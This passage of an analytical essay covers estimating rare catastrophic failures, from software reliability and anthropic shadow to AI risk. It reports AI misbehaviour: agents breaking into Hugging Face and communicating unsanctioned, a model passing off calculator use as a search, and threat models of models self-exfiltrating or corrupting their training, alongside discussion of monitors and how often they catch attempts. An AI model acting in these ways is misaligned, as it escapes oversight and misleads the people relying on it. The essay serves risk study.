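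The remaining hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version errs on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two err together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the failure probability is about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1 percent per hour. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, presumably because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

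Experiments of this kind can refute independence for mediocre software, but they can't show whether excellent versions fail independently. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that joint failures occur at a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, roughly a thousand times the rate that independence implies. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure.

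Testing can be much faster for programs that rarely have to act. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's wait of 1.14 million years shrinks to 16 days. They regard this as little use for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it is encouraging for something like the reactor's shutdown valve. The tester still needs realistic inputs and a way to recognise a wrong answer. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

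### Near misses and simulated disasters

Another way to get more data is to count something more common than the disaster. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested judging self-driving cars by crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. A million miles, which a hundred cars could cover in a year, would be enough to compare crash rates. Martyn Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

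The method also works only if the ratio of crashes to deaths is stable. If self-driving cars crashed half as often as people but their crashes were three times as likely to kill, deaths would rise by 50 percent despite the lower crash count. Some systems also have few near misses to count. Byl and Tedrake's rimless wheel, for example, usually fell without warning.

Simulations can produce disasters that would be unacceptable in reality, but a plain simulation of a one-in-a-billion event needs billions of runs. One remedy is splitting, in which the modeller marks out stages on the way to failure, copies the runs that reach each stage, and continues the copies from there. If there are nine stages and one run in ten gets through each, the probability of failure is $0.1^9 = 10^{-9}$. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs per stage estimate this probability to within about 30 percent, while plain simulation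 would need about 12 billion runs for the same accuracy. Another remedy, importance sampling, makes dangerous events artificially common and gives each simulated failure less weight to compensate. Some researchers face the same problem when they forecast rare outputs of language models.

These methods reduce the error from having too few runs but not the error in the model. For the drone that returns to its line before each gust, raising the standard deviation of the gusts from 0.1 to 0.2 metres cuts the mean lifetime from $2 \times 10^{15}$ years to about 20 days. A simulation could calculate either figure accurately, but which one is right depends on a wind measurement that would hardly matter for predicting an ordinary day's flying. Splitting also gives poor results if the stages don't lie on the usual route to failure.

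### Disasters that would leave no observers

Human extinction is an extreme case, since there is only one humanity and nobody would be left to record the failure. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this biases estimates of natural risks. We can find traces only of disasters that our ancestors survived, so asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions should look rarer in the historical record than they are.

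In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in some past period with probability $P$, and humanity survives it with probability $Q$. Among the histories that contain survivors, the share with a catastrophe is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, this is $0.05/0.55$, or 1 in 11, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would typically see. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They cite a lack of very large recent craters on Earth as possible evidence of this effect. But large impacts are rare enough that we would expect few in any short recent period anyway, and a forum commenter who replotted the data in *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* saw even less sign of the pattern.

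Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion. Survivors do tend to see too few catastrophes for any given $P$. But survival is itself evidence that $P$ is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel. Suppose that there have been $n$ periods with $k$ eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of this history is

$$\binom{n}{k}P^k(1-P)^{n-k} \times Q^k$$

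The factor $Q^k$ does not depend on $P$, so it does not affect which values of $P$ best fit the record. The rest of the expression is the formula for $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin, which is highest at $P = k/n$, the observed frequency.

In a record of 110 periods with $Q = 0.1$, ten eruptions are about 840,000 times as likely under $P = 1/2$ as under $P = 1/11$, given that humanity survived. Ćirković and colleagues emphasise this effect. But survival through all 110 periods is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ times as likely under $P = 1/11$. Survival and ten eruptions together are therefore about $4 \times 10^{18}$ times as likely under $P = 1/11$.

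Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that survival isn't evidence, because we couldn't have observed anything else. Thomas answers with the example of a Martian who watches the Earth and could have seen it destroyed. She and her contemporary on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, so it would be odd if they had to estimate the risk differently. Russian roulette also supports his view, since someone who survives ten rounds with a revolver that holds either one bullet or five should be almost certain that it holds one, even though they could never have observed their own death. His argument requires us to treat our own existence as something we learned rather than as a fixed starting point, which he expects to be controversial. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) still accepts the shadow but estimates that it shortens the Earth's habitable future by only a factor of 10 to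 100 in most plausible cases.

If Thomas is right, as I think he is, the rule of three applies to extinction as it does to rockets. Humanity has survived for roughly 200,000 years, so we can be 95 percent confident that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is below about 1 in 67,000, assuming that the risk has been constant. New technologies have much shorter records. Surviving the 80 or so years since the first nuclear weapons shows only, at the same confidence, that the annual chance of a war that kills everyone is below about 4 percent.

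## AI systems: rates of misbehaviour and the chance of a first catastrophe

People send language models billions of queries a day, so a developer can measure fairly precisely how often a model flatters its users or invents facts. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. How well the measured rates indicate safety depends on how much harm a few bad decisions can do.

### When good average behaviour is enough

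In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour over long periods matters. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but its developers can keep collecting data and retraining it until it adapts. This assumes that no AI system can seize control of resources or corrupt its own training before the retraining takes effect.

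Call a decision aligned if it is the one that a system with the intended goals would make. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and makes only aligned decisions afterwards. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one decision can make to this value, and let $k$ be the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from what it did. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

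$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Ignoring constants, with $\rho = 1$ point and $k = 100$, the total loss over a million decisions is 100,000 points, an average of 0.1 points per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, the average is 0.01 points.

The argument splits the total loss into one term per decision. If $y_t$ is the actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned one, then

$$U_0(y_0^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big)$$

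because making decision $y_t$ and acting well from then on is worth exactly as much as making the aligned decision at step $t+1$. Each term is the loss from a single decision, which is what training tries to reduce. For a well-behaved (convex) class of training problems, the standard method keeps the sum within the desired limit. Neural networks aren't in that class, and Christiano argues only informally that something similar should hold for them.

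Because $U_t$ includes everything that follows from a decision, this score counts the loss from a trap, which some definitions of regret can omit. But a trap makes $\rho$ enormous. If each of a million decisions is worth one point and a single wrong decision could lose all million points, then $\rho$ is a million. Even with $k = 1$, the bound is a billion points, a thousand times more than there is to lose, so the guarantee is worthless.

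The low-stakes condition describes a system's environment, so the same model can meet it in one job and not in another. A model that suggests recipes probably meets it, but wouldn't if it also had permission to delete the only copy of a hospital's records.

Christiano himself points out that low stakes don't guarantee safety. Even if every big change had to be spread over thousands of days, the situation could still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Retraining only helps if the trainers can tell good decisions from bad ones, including decisions whose effects appear years later. If they can't, a society might leave its viability kernel without anyone noticing the decisions that led to it.

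### From a rate per task to a first failure

Where one failure is enough for a catastrophe, a rate per task has to become a probability over all the tasks. If each of $n$ independent tasks fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If a system fails on average once per billion tasks and performs a billion tasks, the expected number of failures is 1, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

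| Expected failures, $np$ | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The two columns are nearly equal when failures are unlikely, so they are easy to confuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate that a one-in-a-million risk per query produces an average of one harmful output a day at a million queries a day. That average is right, but their formula also gives the chance of at least one harmful output as 1 instead of 0.63.

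Over a billion tasks, an AI system with 99.9 percent accuracy can be expected to fail a million times, and one with 99.999 percent accuracy 10,000 times. To limit the chance of even one failure to 1 percent, the failure rate has to be about one in 100 billion. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that models that all exceed 99.9 percent accuracy still differ by a factor of up to 2.4 in their estimated failure rates.

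By the rule of three, a clean record gives little assurance about an equally long period ahead. Heavy use doesn't supply the missing evidence, because the number of future tasks usually grows with the number of past ones.

### Copies that fail together

Independence is a poor assumption for copies of one model, since they share its flaws. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a hidden flaw that makes it fail once in a million tasks, and that without the flaw it never fails. Its average failure rate is still one in a billion, but the chance of any failure in a billion tasks is 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent. If the model does have the flaw, it will fail about 1,000 times in those billion tasks.

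Whether independent failures or a shared flaw is worse depends on how many failures a catastrophe requires. If one is enough, the shared flaw is safer for a given average failure rate. If it takes 100, a catastrophe is practically impossible with independent failures but has a 0.1 percent chance with a shared flaw.

Shared flaws are especially harmful where developers use one model to check another. If three reviewers each miss 1 percent of dangerous actions independently, all three miss one in a million. If half of each reviewer's misses are shared by all three, they all miss at least 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times as many. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agreement among agents can make such a mistake look reliable.

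Using several models helps less than it would if they failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's software experiment with five coding agents, which used 23 models to write 48 versions of the original program. The versions again shared many failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

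Better models may make the problem worse. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies made more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. It is unclear whether this holds outside those markets, but buyers shouldn't assume that a second supplier provides an independent check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, including in health care and finance.

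Agents can also influence one another. According to the evaluation organisation METR (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact were communicating during the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Such contact can turn one failure into many. If each failing agent causes an average of 0.5 others to fail, one initial failure leads to two in total. At an average of 0.9 it leads to ten, and above 1 the failures can keep spreading until no agents are left to fail.

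### Forecasting failures too rare for tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what a model would do over many more queries than anyone had tested. They started from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. A test that samples one answer per query shows only whether the behaviour occurred in that answer. But the underlying probabilities vary smoothly, and their largest values grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises.

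Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\beta}$$

Jones and colleagues fit the constants $C$ and $\beta$ to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve to larger $n$. If $Q(100)$ is one in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000, $-\ln Q$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If every further tenfold increase in $n$ reduces it by a third again, $Q$ reaches 1.7 percent at 100,000 queries and 6.5 percent at a million, even though a test of 1,000 queries might have shown nothing wrong.

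From the whole distribution they also forecast what they call the aggregate risk,

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of the $i$th query. This is the failure probability over $n$ queries. It can be high even if no single query is risky.

The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 test queries, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Their method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

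The average error, however, was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If that average and the 72 percent describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000. For the aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average factor of about 20, so the actual risk could easily be 2 percent when the forecast is 0.1 percent.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most about a thousandfold. Their new queries came from the same source as the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. In most of the experiments, the behaviour being forecast was producing one particular sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word also gave good forecasts.

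Angell and colleagues eased that last restriction by using importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, which let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it on small open models.

Their results also show that testing only one wording of a question can miss a much higher risk from another. The model Phi-4 had an estimated $5 \times 10^{-12}$ chance of giving a harmful answer to one offensive question. For an innocent rewording with the same meaning, the estimate was 0.0015, about 300 million times higher.

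In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use splitting, which needs no access to a model's internals. Their stages are increasingly bad answers to randomly generated prompts. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. The estimated probability depends on how they generate the prompts, and they say it isn't an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

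Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), they took conversations that users had held with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for using the web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search. The forecasts for that model were no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change, but they did better for behaviours whose rates had changed a lot.

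This is good evidence about misbehaviour that people can correct after release, but much weaker evidence about catastrophes. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only a 9.5 percent chance of including such a failure, but a billion real conversations would include about a hundred of them.

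### Agents and points of no return

An AI agent that uses tools can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. It might read customer records, write a summary and email the file to someone outside the company. *SafetyDrift*, by Dhodapkar and Pishori, models such runs and treats a violation as an absorbing state. In this model, an agent at any of the four lower risk levels eventually commits a violation with probability 1. The probability of a violation within five steps is 46.3 percent from the "mild" level and 29.5 percent from the "critical" level.

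It seems odd that "mild" is more dangerous than "critical". The explanation is that these figures mix four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% |
| Fixing code | 67 | 3% |

Communication tasks account for a disproportionate share of the time spent at the mild level. An agent at the mild level in a communication task has an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps, compared with less than 5 percent from any level in the two technical kinds of task. A single transition probability for all agents is therefore inaccurate for almost all of them.

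The eventual violation probability is 1 mostly because of how Dhodapkar and Pishori set up the chain. They attribute it to their rule that an agent's exposure to data and use of tools can never decrease, but an agent that only reads public files could follow that rule and stay at the safe level forever. The result also requires a positive chance of moving up from every level and, most importantly, no state for a finished task. If an agent at the critical level had a 7 percent chance of a violation at each step, as in the data, and a 12.5 percent chance of finishing, its eventual violation probability would be $0.07/(0.07+0.125)$, or 36 percent. Dhodapkar and Pishori recognise that real agents finish and stop, and they recommend using the probability of a violation within the expected length of the task.

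They argue that the violated state is absorbing because nobody can "unleak data or unsend an email". This is true of an actual leak, but their labels don't always identify one. A run counts as a violation if the agent has had access to sensitive data, has used the network and has done something irreversible. The classifier can't see whether an email contained any of the data, so an agent that removed every name could still end up in the violated state.

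The violated state in the chain is also permanent only because the researchers chose to make it absorbing. Exposure and tool use never fall, but the reversibility rating can change at each step, so under the scoring rules alone an agent could leave the violated state by taking a reversible action next. Making the state absorbing was sensible for leaks of confidential data, but it would be wrong for a misconfigured server that someone can restore from a backup.

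For irreversible leaks, the most useful result may be the warning time. A monitor based on the chain flagged 36 of the 38 violating runs in the test set, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. If a person could stop every flagged run, violations would fall by a factor of 19, but the two leaks the monitor missed would still be permanent.

### What developers report

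Developers now publish reports on the risk of catastrophe from their models, but they usually give the main ratings in words rather than as a rate per task or a probability over a stated period. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic called the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, but found several of the supporting claims weak. The reviewers added that they would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is only weak evidence by itself, because four weeks without a major incident are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a weekly chance of one as high as 53 percent. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR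 judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported another "very low" rating, for the risk from models that automate research.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic's August 2026 report defines risk as the expected total catastrophic harm and breaks it into factors, roughly how likely a kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely safeguards are to fail. But the report also rates the factors in words, such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied. If "low" means anything from 1 to 10 percent, the product of two low probabilities could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The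 ratings show that the risk went up but not by how much.

Expected harm, like expected cost, does not show whether recovery is possible. A 10 percent chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance of one that kills 100 million both have an expected toll of 100 deaths, but only the second disaster might be beyond recovery.

The August report separates reversible from irreversible threats. For reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a misbehaving model would probably try many times, that monitors would catch at least one attempt, and that staff would then fix the problem. If a monitor has an independent 50 percent chance of catching each attempt, it has a 99.9 percent chance of catching at least one of ten. But if the first attempt would do permanent damage unless caught, the relevant figure is the 50 percent chance of catching it. Anthropic therefore argues separately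 about irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and expects its staff to contain them before they cause harm.

Researchers can easily ask experts for the probability of an event within a set period. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks from 2025 to 2030. Such answers are opinions and may be badly wrong, but they are specific enough to compare with one another and with later events.

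### One catastrophe for everyone

The length of the period matters even more for a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation. An annual risk of 0.1 percent adds up to 9.5 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. Two people who agree about the risk can therefore quote figures that differ by a factor of almost 100, because one gives the risk per year and the other the risk per century.

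The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that confusing cumulative risk with risk per century leads people to overestimate the value of reducing existential risk. Arguments for doing so often start from a small reduction in the cumulative risk over humanity's whole future, which no single century controls. To have even a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk of less than one in two million per century.

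Suppose the risk is 10 percent in every century. Humanity would then survive nine more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that average to ten, a gain of only one century, because the later risks remain. It would raise the chance of surviving the next hundred centuries from 0.0027 to 0.0030 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is high in every century should therefore expect less from a temporary reduction than someone who thinks it is low.

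The answer changes if most of the danger lies in a single transition, such as the arrival of AI systems more capable than people. Suppose this transition carries a 10 percent risk and the risk afterwards is one in 100,000 per century. The expected future after the transition is then 100,000 centuries, so cutting the transition risk by one percentage point adds 1,000 centuries on average. If the risk were instead a constant 10 percent per century, the same cut in one century's risk would add only a tenth of a century. The argument for concentrating on AI now therefore relies heavily on the assumption that later centuries will be much safer.

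That assumption is hard to test. Advanced AI might protect people from other dangers, or each new generation of systems might bring its own risk. Thirty generations with a 1 percent risk each would carry a total risk of 26 percent, and the total would keep rising as long as developers built new generations.

Another objection is that many AI disasters would be at least partly recoverable. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview, Christiano said he was more optimistic than some of his colleagues partly because he thought there were several "saving throws", or further chances to avoid a bad outcome after something has gone wrong. If there were a 10 percent risk of losing control of AI systems, and then three independent chances to regain it, each with even odds, the risk of permanent loss would be 1.25 percent.

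The objection is a good reason not to count every serious AI accident as the end of civilisation. However, the chances to recover may not be independent. If all three depended on people understanding what the systems were doing, one failure to understand could remove them all, and the risk would stay close to 10 percent.

A society can also be more fragile while it recovers. Suppose the risk of permanent collapse is normally 1 percent a decade, but 5 percent in the decade after a major AI disaster, while power grids and governments are still weak. Counting the disaster as fully reversible would leave out the extra four percentage points of risk, as well as the deaths it caused.
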